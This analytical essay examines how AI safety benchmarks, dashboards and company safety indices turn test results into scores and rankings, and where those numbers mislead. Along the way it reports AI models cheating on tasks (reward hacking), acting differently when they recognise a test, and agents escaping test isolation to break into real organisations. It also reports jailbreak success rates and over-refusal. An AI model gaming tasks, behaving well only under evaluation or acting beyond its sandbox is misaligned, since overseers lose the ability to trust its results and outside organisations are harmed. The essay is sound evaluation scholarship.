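Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. If one model is more capable and less safe than another, it is riskier under any formula in which capability adds to risk and safety reduces it. Foster and colleagues use the same reasoning to test whether a ranking holds under every choice of weights. Two models on the frontier fail that test, so their order depends on the formula.

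### A formula with a slider

One such formula comes from a public dashboard built around the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, describe how they tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They grouped the results under the code's four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Higher scores are safer. The final score is

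score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the model's safety score, c is its capability on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of general ability), and w is a weight that the user sets with a slider. At w = 0, only safety counts. At w = 1, only capability counts, and the weakest model gets the best score.

In the table, models X and Y are hypothetical, and the other three are extreme cases. The last column shows a simpler measure, which multiplies a model's tendency to behave harmfully (100 − s) by its capability.

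| Model | s | c | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.5 | (100 − s) × c/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60.0 | 6 |
| Y | 70 | 20 | 70 | 74.8 | 6 |
| Always harmful, no capability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never harmful, full capability | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always harmful, full capability | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

X ranks as safer than Y if only safety counts, but Y ranks as safer once w exceeds about 0.27. The two are equally risky under the simple product. Test results can't show which answer is right, because the answers come from different assumptions about how capability and behaviour combine to cause harm.

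The formula handles extreme cases poorly. At w = 0.5, the last three models all get 0, the worst possible score, although under the simple product only the last one poses any risk. The formula gives a good score only to models that are both safe and weak, whereas under the product either quality is enough. Caution could justify marking down a capable model with perfect safety results, since tests miss some failures and attackers find ways around safeguards, but giving the worst score to a model that can't do anything is harder to defend.

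The capability measure covers general ability, which may be a poor guide to skill in a specific area such as virology. Another organisation produces the measure and can revise it. If a harder version of the capability index cut X's value of c from 60 to 50, X's score at w = 0.5 would rise from 60 to 67 even though the model had not changed.

The slider lets users see how much the ranking depends on w. Most composite indices fix their weights in advance, so readers have to take the result on trust.

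### Weights and grades on the EU dashboard

Each risk category's score appears, from the published figures, to be the plain average of its graded tests, and the overall score the plain average of the four categories. Loss of control has only one test, a multiple-choice test about seeking power, self-protection and backing other AI systems against humans, so that test counts for a quarter of the overall score. Manipulation has eleven tests, so each counts for about 2 per cent. CDC's vulnerability index, by contrast, gives each variable equal weight, so a theme with only one variable has little weight.

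The eleven manipulation tests also show that a test affects the category score more when developers' scores on it are more spread out. Scores for the nine developers range from 40.5 to 47.9 on a test of how favourably models rate democratic and autocratic leaders. They range from 0.2 to 75.4 on a test of whether a model's view of human rights changes with the role it is playing. Going from worst to best adds only 0.7 points to the category score on the first test, but 6.8 on the second. Mistral, which comes last overall, has the best score on the test about leaders, but its lead there barely helps its category score.

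The EU dashboard converts every score to one of fifteen grades, from F− to A+. Emmerson and colleagues call the grades absolute because they don't depend on how other models perform. All 18 models could get an A, and if every model became safer, the grades would improve. Bitsight bases its letter grades for companies on percentiles, so they always spread companies out.

Fixed grades don't necessarily measure absolute risk, however. The published grades fit fifteen equal bands of about 6.7 points, which aren't tied to any level of harm. The tests don't indicate that a model with a B+ is safe enough to release or that one with a C isn't. Bands also exaggerate small differences. For example, Anthropic gets a B for cyber offence with 73.3 and a B+ overall with 73.5.

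Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then rate 13 statements about it. Twenty participants agreed that they understood what the score represents, but only ten agreed that they understood what it does not represent. The sample was small, and participants rated their own understanding, which they may have overestimated. Even so, the result suggests that a clear score can leave readers unsure of its limits.

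### Averages and worst cases

Developers may have trained their models on public benchmarks, so Emmerson and colleagues altered the questions. They changed each request in four ways, for example by rewording it or asking the model to reconsider its answer. They also placed it in a realistic scenario with background documents and pressure to finish a task. The dashboard's average score covers all the altered versions, while its worst-case score is the average of each request's lowest result.

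| Model | Average score | Position | Worst-case score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.92 | 1 | 73.22 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 11 | 35.83 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 12 | 50.28 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.31 | 13 | 49.28 | 12 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.81 | 18 | 16.22 | 18 |

Scores are 15 to 37 points lower in the worst case than on average, but no model moves more than two places in the ranking. The ranks alone therefore make the choice between average and worst case seem unimportant, even though Llama's score falls by half and the gap between it and Gemma grows from almost nothing to more than 14 points.

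Some of this fall is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of failing on each of five versions of a request, independently of the others. Its average score is 90, but it passes all five versions only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so its worst-case score is 59. If it instead fails every version of a tenth of requests and passes every version of the rest, both scores are 90. The worst-case score measures how easily a change of wording can turn a refusal into an answer. This matters most against attackers, who can keep rewording a request, while the average is closer to what happens when someone asks once.

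The scenarios affected models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72.1 on the original questions but 51.5 in the scenarios, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85.8 to 90.7. A ranking based only on the original questions would not have shown this difference.

Altering the questions can also change what they test. A human checker judged that 80 of 96 sampled alterations kept the original harm, but only half of the paraphrases and tone changes to manipulation questions did. The manipulation scores may therefore partly compare answers to different requests.

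### Safety scores that reward refusal

A model that refused every request would do very well on many safety tests. Emmerson and colleagues check for this by asking legitimate questions about computer security, but they leave the results out of the grades. Mistral's models score best, at 98.8, and Anthropic's score worst, at 54.6. The ranking of the nine developers on this test is almost the reverse of their overall safety ranking. The top developers' safety scores may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to answer, which protects against misuse but also leaves honest users without answers.

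Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark reports risk and over-refusal separately. It contains more than 1,000 prompts that seek help with weapons, terrorism or crime, each paired with a similar but harmless prompt. The leaderboard ranks models by their average risk score on the harmful prompts and also shows how often they refuse the harmless ones. Readers can therefore distinguish a careful model from one that refuses too much, which they couldn't do from a single combined score.

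### Results that show a level

Some publishers don't produce an overall score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, gives the results of 17 benchmarks separately. For reward hacking, meaning cheating to complete a task, it reports the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds percentile ranks for four models, calculated as if they were the whole comparison group.

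| Model | Runs with cheating | Percentile rank among the four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 100 |

The first and last steps in percentile are equal, but one represents 0.3 percentage points and the other 10.6. The percentiles also don't show that the two OpenAI models rarely cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for other models, including 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Adding these two to the ranking would make Gemini 4 Hydrogen look safer, although it would still cheat in nearly one run in five.

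The rates for chemical weapons and prompt injection are based on different numbers of attempts. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports the chance that a jailbreak works in one attempt, which is 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, iAfrica quotes figures that cover up to 15 attacks. These range from 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

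The chance of a successful jailbreak depends heavily on the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would raise the chance of a successful chemical jailbreak to 19 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 59 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Neon's risk would then be about three times GPT-6.2 Astra's, compared with four times for a single attempt. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some requests are harder to get through than others. The tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

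Absolute levels also show change over time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models can now complete more than 40 per cent of software tasks that would take a person an hour, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023.

Human performance offers a reference point outside the group of models. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, publishes a Bio Capabilities Index alongside the scores of human experts and reports that leading models have overtaken the experts. This comparison is a better guide to danger than a model's rank, because it concerns knowledge that previously only trained specialists had. But it still measures capability, which doesn't by itself determine how likely harm is, since most virologists never make a weapon.

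### Capability thresholds

Developers' own safety policies use fixed levels of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. One element they share is the capability threshold, a level at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

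Any number of models can cross a capability threshold, including all of them or none, whereas the percentile thresholds for trucking companies flag a set share of the group. If every developer's next model could help a novice build a weapon, every developer would have to act, including the one whose model ranked as least dangerous.

Thresholds also tie a result to a decision, unlike the letter grades on the EU dashboard. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, use three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with monitoring, and one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its developer must suspend development or release until the risk is low enough.

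A threshold reduces a range of capability to two outcomes. A model just below the threshold gets the same treatment as one far below it, although the first may need only a small improvement to cross. A threshold also doesn't include a probability of harm. Two people can agree that an ability would pose "severe risk" while one expects a disaster every ten years and the other every thousand.

Developers sometimes rely on relative evidence to decide whether a new model needs a full assessment. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes "relative capability assessments", which compare a new model with earlier ones to infer relative risk. If experts have judged one model acceptable and a new one does consistently worse on biology tests, the new model is unlikely to add much biological risk.

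This comparison is sound because the earlier model has its own assessment. It becomes less reliable if each model serves as the reference for the next. Suppose a developer treats a new model as equivalent whenever it scores no more than 5 per cent above its predecessor. After ten such releases, the latest model could score 63 per cent above the only one that had a full assessment.

An assessment of a single model, such as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), has no comparison group, so it can't rank the model's risk. DeepSeek commissioned that assessment but could not revise or veto the findings, and the two organisations agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome.

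### From a test result to a risk

Even a clear failure rate is only one part of absolute risk. A simple estimate of the harm from a model over a year would be

expected harm = number of uses × harmful behaviour per use × share not stopped by other safeguards × average damage

A test mainly measures how often a model cheats per run. Suppose people run GPT-6.2 Astra 100 million times a year and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 1 million times. At the rates in Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat 800,000 times and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 186,000 times, even though Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheats 23 times as often per run. A company choosing between them should look at the rate, while a regulator concerned with total harm should look at the totals. The same distinction applies to FEMA's figures for Dallas, since the county's losses are high partly because so many people live there.

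For misuse, the number and skill of attackers matter too. In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, 2.8 per cent of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants got past a safeguard. If every attempt had the same 2.8 per cent chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. Either many participants gave up early or a skilled minority achieved most of the successes, and probably both. A model could therefore be quite safe against casual misuse but still vulnerable to an expert.

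A model may also be used under different conditions from those it was tested in. A developer may add filters that the tester's version lacks, or a customer may run an open model without any. A cheating rate also doesn't measure severity, since a skipped step in a school project and a falsified safety check count equally.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) announces a review by more than 100 experts, which found that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats in 20 per cent of the rest. Its measured cheating rate is 4 per cent, but its rate in real use is 20 per cent if it never mistakes real work for a test.

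Some models may recognise tests more often than others, which could affect rankings as well as levels. The Center for AI Safety noted that Anthropic's own audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the leader of the Risk Index, had found that the model tended to be aware that it was being evaluated. Its score of 33.6 does not show how much this awareness helped.

Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the same expert review as saying that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The review calls this an "evaluation gap" and adds that data on how common and severe AI-related harms are remains limited for the vast majority of risks. Turning a test result into an estimate of expected harm, or checking that estimate afterwards, requires this data.

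### Estimating absolute risk

Engineers who assess nuclear plants also have little data on disasters. In probabilistic risk assessment, they break the path to an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities. The same approach could work for AI. For a biological attack, an analyst might estimate the number of serious attempts per year, the chance that a model provides decisive help, the chance that the attempt then succeeds, and the number of deaths if it does.

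This method lets readers challenge each assumption and see where a test result enters the calculation, but uncertainty grows with each step. Suppose the analyst is 90 per cent confident that each of the four estimates is within a factor of three of the true value. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty in the product is a factor of nine either way. A central estimate of 10 deaths a year would then be compatible with anything from about 1 to 90. If all four estimates were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 81.

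Testing can narrow some of these ranges, but it works poorly for rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 10 million real uses a year would produce about 30,000 failures. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million runs without a failure, all under realistic conditions.

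Established methods may also need adapting to systems that can perform so many tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by researchers from Oxford, MIT, Stanford and other institutions, is about the unresolved questions.

The ratio of two models' risks can be more certain than the risk estimate for either one. If the same attackers can use both models, the number of attempts, the chance of success after decisive help and the death toll are the same for both and cancel out of the ratio. Only the two chances of decisive help remain. If every quantity is independently uncertain by a factor of three, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about five, while each model's absolute risk is uncertain by a factor of nine. An analyst may therefore know which model is riskier without knowing whether either is safe enough to release.

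## Safety rankings of AI developers

Other publishers rate the companies that build AI models on how each company tests its models, who can stop a release and what the company tells the public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. The fourth edition (2026) grades nine companies against fixed standards, and none of them got better than a C+.

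Much of the publicity is about how the companies rank. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) calls the index a "semiannual safety ranking". The institute encourages this reading too. Hardin (2025) announced an earlier edition on its behalf under the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*.

### How the experts grade companies

The summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains.

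| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How a company identifies and treats risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
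| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, incident reports, positions on regulation |

The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts read this evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain, although not every expert grades every domain. An F counts as 0, a C as 2 and an A as 4, with 0.3 more or less for a plus or minus, so an A+ is 4.3. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

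The grading sheets describe absolute standards, so all nine companies could get an A, or all could get an F. Each expert decides how much each indicator counts within a domain.

The six domains have equal weight, but those with more widely spread grades affect the order more, as with the tests on the EU dashboard. In the summer edition, going from the worst grade to the best adds about 0.5 points to a company's overall score for Governance and Accountability (F to B) but only about 0.2 for Existential Safety (F to D+). Existential Safety, the domain most directly concerned with catastrophe, therefore separates the companies least.

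### The scores as percentile ranks

The table shows the eight winter scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), along with the summer scores. The institute doesn't publish percentiles, but converting its scores to percentiles shows what information would be lost. A higher percentile here means better practices.

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Percentile | Summer 2026 score | Percentile |
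|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 100 | 2.66 | 100 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 85.7 | 2.28 | 87.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 71.4 | 2.01 | 75.0 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 57.1 | 0.65 | 25.0 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 42.9 | 0.88 | 50.0 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 28.6 | 1.32 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 14.3 | 0.47 | 12.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0 | 0.87 | 37.5 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | 0 |

In winter, third-placed Google DeepMind scored 0.91 points higher than xAI, which scored only 0.05 points higher than Z.ai. Both gaps become 14.3 percentile points, although the first gap in scores is 18 times as large. The percentiles hide the divide between the top three companies and the rest, which the institute's report stressed. They also spread the bottom five companies from 0 to 57, although only 0.19 points separated their scores.

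By summer, seven of the eight companies had lower scores, and their average had fallen from 1.56 to 1.39. Yet four of those seven had moved up in percentile rank. Alibaba Cloud's score fell by 0.11 points, but its percentile rank rose from 0 to 37.5 because xAI and DeepSeek lost more points and Mistral joined the list below it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai rose only because Mistral joined.

### Whether the two editions are comparable

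The top three companies' scores fell by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 points, and their ranks did not change. These falls are too small to show that the companies became less careful. If five experts grade a domain and one of them lowers a company's grade by a single step, such as from B to B-minus, the domain average falls by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01, the same amount that Anthropic's score fell.

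The panel and the indicators also changed. Two of the eight winter reviewers left and one joined. The institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use to Current Harms. It kept the rest largely stable so that readers could follow companies over time, but a shift of a few hundredths in a score could still reflect any of these changes.

OpenAI's small drop in score lowered its grade from a C+ to a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. The summer report's table lists the C, although one passage in the text still lists a C+.

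The domain grades changed more than the totals:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B to C+ | B to C+ | C+ (same) |
| Current Harms | C+ to B- | C- to C | C (same) |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ to B- | C+ (same) | C+ to C |
| Existential Safety | D to D+ | D to D+ | D (same) |
| Governance and Accountability | B- to B | C+ to C | C- (same) |
| Information Sharing | A- to B+ | B to B- | C to B- |

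Anthropic's grades rose in four domains and fell in two, and the changes almost cancelled out. Its grade for Safety Frameworks rose even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from earlier commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the others disagreed or gave more weight to the framework's detail.

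Anthropic's first place was more secure in winter, when it had the best score in every domain. By Foster and colleagues' test, no choice of domain weights could have put another company first. In summer, OpenAI led on Risk Assessment, so enough weight on that domain would have put it ahead of Anthropic.

Larger changes, such as xAI's loss of 0.52 points, are more likely to be meaningful, but they are still hard to interpret because experts can become stricter under the same written standards. Z.ai and DeepSeek went from D to F for governance, and the reviewers' main complaint was that the companies had published so little to assess. Companies that have published almost nothing have little room to publish less, so part of this fall may come from higher expectations. The institute could check this by asking the new panel to regrade some of the winter evidence.

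### What first place means

Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, describes Anthropic as "the safest AI company in the world" according to the experts, and contrasts this with reports linking its technology to an American missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. In grading Anthropic's practices, the experts criticised its military work, but they did not estimate how much harm the company was likely to cause. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treats the grades as raising questions about how AI suppliers govern themselves, which is closer to what the experts assessed.

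A company can have better safety practices than its rivals and still pose more risk, because its models are more capable. The Future of Life Institute illustrates this with Mythos, an Anthropic system that found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Mythos could write working attacks on them for as little as $50 a run.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) does not estimate absolute risk, and its grade point averages cannot be compared with such estimates. On the index's web page, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its reviewers, calls for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirement for nuclear reactors. He says companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

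The grades also depend heavily on disclosure. The institute can't verify what companies claim, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. It does not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish that information. A secretive company with good internal controls will therefore score too low, and one that publishes good policies but ignores them will score too high.

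Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a better reason to doubt the level of the grades than their order. If every expert marked half a grade too harshly, every score would be too low, but the companies would mostly keep their places. Mistral's objection, which does concern the order, is that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Reviewers had other reasons for Mistral's low grade, including weak benchmark results and the lack of a published safety framework.

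### Twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria

A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100 per cent if it meets the highest possible standard. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

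| Dimension | Median of twelve | Best company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The last column describes an imaginary company that copies whichever framework does best on each criterion. It would score 51 per cent overall, nearly three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what their rivals already do. But it would be only about halfway to the standard, which comes from other industries. Anthropic's place at the 100th percentile would not show how much companies could improve by copying each other, or how far short of the standard they would still be.

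These percentages rate what a framework commits a company to, not whether the commitments are good or what share of risk they remove. A company can define a danger threshold clearly but set it too high. It can also break its commitments, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its safety test results. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 per cent.

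Meta scores 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, but the institute's winter index put Google DeepMind almost a point ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that other ratings cover more than frameworks, including research and documents about specific models. This can't be the whole explanation, because the institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ for their frameworks alone, using indicators that SaferAI had developed. The reviewers must have judged the documents differently or given the indicators different weights.

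Changing the weights alone could reverse Meta's small overall lead over Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind scores 27 per cent on risk treatment, compared with Meta's 20 per cent, and doubling the weight of that dimension would put Google DeepMind ahead overall.

Every company scores below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. This is the most serious gap for anyone interested in absolute risk. Companies tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how likely or how large a harm would have to be. None publishes estimates of probability and severity for the risks it describes, so an outside rater has no figures to check.

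### Break-ins disclosed after the index closed

The institute stopped collecting evidence for the summer edition on 3 June 2026. Within two months, both top companies had a type of failure that the grades could not have reflected. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

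Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests dated back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). At least some of the testing therefore took place before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but experts who rely on public information could not have known about it.

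Ranking first and second in the index thus did not show that either company could keep its agents inside a test. The reviewers had raised a related concern about OpenAI, which told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use within the company, leaving that period largely unassessed.

The break-ins are evidence that the leaders' practices were worse than they looked, but they don't show that the ranking was wrong. Changing the order would require similar evidence about the other seven companies. A company that seldom tests its agents' hacking skills has few chances to have such an accident, and one that publishes little may not report it.

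Suppose company A runs 10,000 hacking tests a year, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a break-in, and discloses every break-in. Company B runs 100 tests a year, each with a 1 in 500 chance, and discloses one break-in in ten. The public will hear of about two break-ins a year at A and one every 50 years at B, although each of B's tests is ten times as likely to lead to a break-in.

A fair test of the index would compare the grades with later incidents, as FMCSA did with its percentiles for trucking companies. It would also adjust for how much each company tests and how widely people use its models. With only nine companies and uneven disclosure, the result would be very uncertain. The next panel can at least use the new indicator on major incidents to count the break-ins.

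### Judging risk against competitors

Some companies include comparisons with their rivals in their safety rules. They rely on marginal risk, the risk that a system adds relative to a chosen baseline. The baseline can be a world without AI, the models available in a past year, the company's previous model or a competitor's model.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen safety frameworks as they stood in October 2025. At least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the added risk would be small. In that case, it would also press the US government to regulate.

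OpenAI set stricter conditions. Before weakening its safeguards, it would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released such a system, conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

That last condition would preserve OpenAI's rank but not its level of safety. If a rival's safeguards stop 50 per cent of attacks, OpenAI could lower its own rate from 99 per cent to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the rival, while letting through 40 times as many attacks as before. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this.

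By summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do.

There is a reasonable case for such rules. If an attacker can easily get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a company's own safeguards prevent nothing. They may even make things worse if the careful company loses customers and influence because of them.

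But the attacker has to know about the unprotected model and be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues doubt both. They think a second weakly protected model would probably add some risk, since an attacker can combine the strengths of two models. The company would also have to judge a rival's abilities and safeguards correctly, often from incomplete public documents, when it has a commercial reason to reach a convenient answer.

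The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, more people will be harmed when a second company releases one that is just as bad. Similarly, if two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent.

### How small increases add up

Suppose ten companies each have a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. Each company may weaken its safeguards if this adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. The companies take turns, each weakening its safeguards once per round.

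| Rounds completed | Risk from each model | Chance of at least one catastrophe a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 10.5% |

Every decision follows the rule, but after ten rounds the total risk is more than ten times as high. Each step is a smaller fraction of the existing risk than the step before. The ten companies are equally risky at the end of every round, so a percentile ranking would be the same in the last row as in the first. A fixed limit of 2 per cent on the total risk would have stopped the process early in the second round.

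Williams and colleagues call this gradual process a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster one, in which a single company abandons its safeguards and the rest follow to stay competitive.

In some cases, no company adds any marginal risk. In an example from the same brief, a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

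Meta's 2025 framework has a similar problem because it counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical, because the scenario could occur with the other one. It is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

Williams and colleagues themselves say that marginal risk is generally a sensible approach and is easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare. A comparison, such as the ratio of two models' risks, can be informative even if nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

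This is a strong argument against companies using only absolute probabilities, but it doesn't justify using competitors as the baseline. A company could instead compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023. In the example above, each company would then see that its contribution had grown elevenfold by the tenth round, instead of another small step. Someone would still have to add up the contributions of all ten companies, which none of them can do alone.

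Other industries rarely excuse a company because its rivals are worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare systems, but it requires a new one to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, whereas the developers' rules allow comparison with a rival whose safeguards are worse.

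### Do ratings make companies safer?

Rankings might do some good even if they measure risk poorly. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies care about their reputations, particularly when these affect recruitment or relations with regulators. Comparisons also show what is feasible, since rivals can't easily call outside audits impractical once one company has hired an auditor. The researchers also warn that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for show.

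The direct evidence comes mostly from the institute. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He also said that more than half of them had answered it, after showing little or no interest at first. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, had likewise presented five companies' answers as a win for transparency.

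Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so companies have a reason to answer even if they change nothing else. Five companies answered in summer, the same number as in winter, even though the list had grown from eight to nine. Meta answered in summer and xAI did not.

The companies' actions after the winter edition are more informative, because the institute had told each company how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". It had advised Meta to answer the survey, share more about its safety tests and take part in more voluntary reporting. By summer, Meta had answered the survey and carried out more internal and outside tests, and its score had risen from 1.10 to 1.32. Anthropic had published the whistleblowing policy it had promised.

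Other advice had little visible effect. The institute asked Anthropic in both editions to replace vague thresholds with measurable ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud still had no published safety framework, and four leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause. New laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice also gave companies reasons to publish more, and Meta had reorganised its leadership. The index may have contributed to Meta's progress, but comparing two editions can't separate its influence from these other causes.

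Researchers could check whether companies improve faster on the practices that the index grades than on similar practices it ignores. That result would be clearer evidence that the index influences companies, but it would not show that risk has fallen, because a company could improve the graded practices and neglect the others.

A company's incentive to improve also depends on whether it cares more about its grade or its rank. Anthropic could have lost almost 0.4 points in the summer edition and stayed first, so its rank gave it little reason to improve, though its C+ grade gave it more. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were only 0.01 points apart, so a change far too small to improve safety could have reversed their order.
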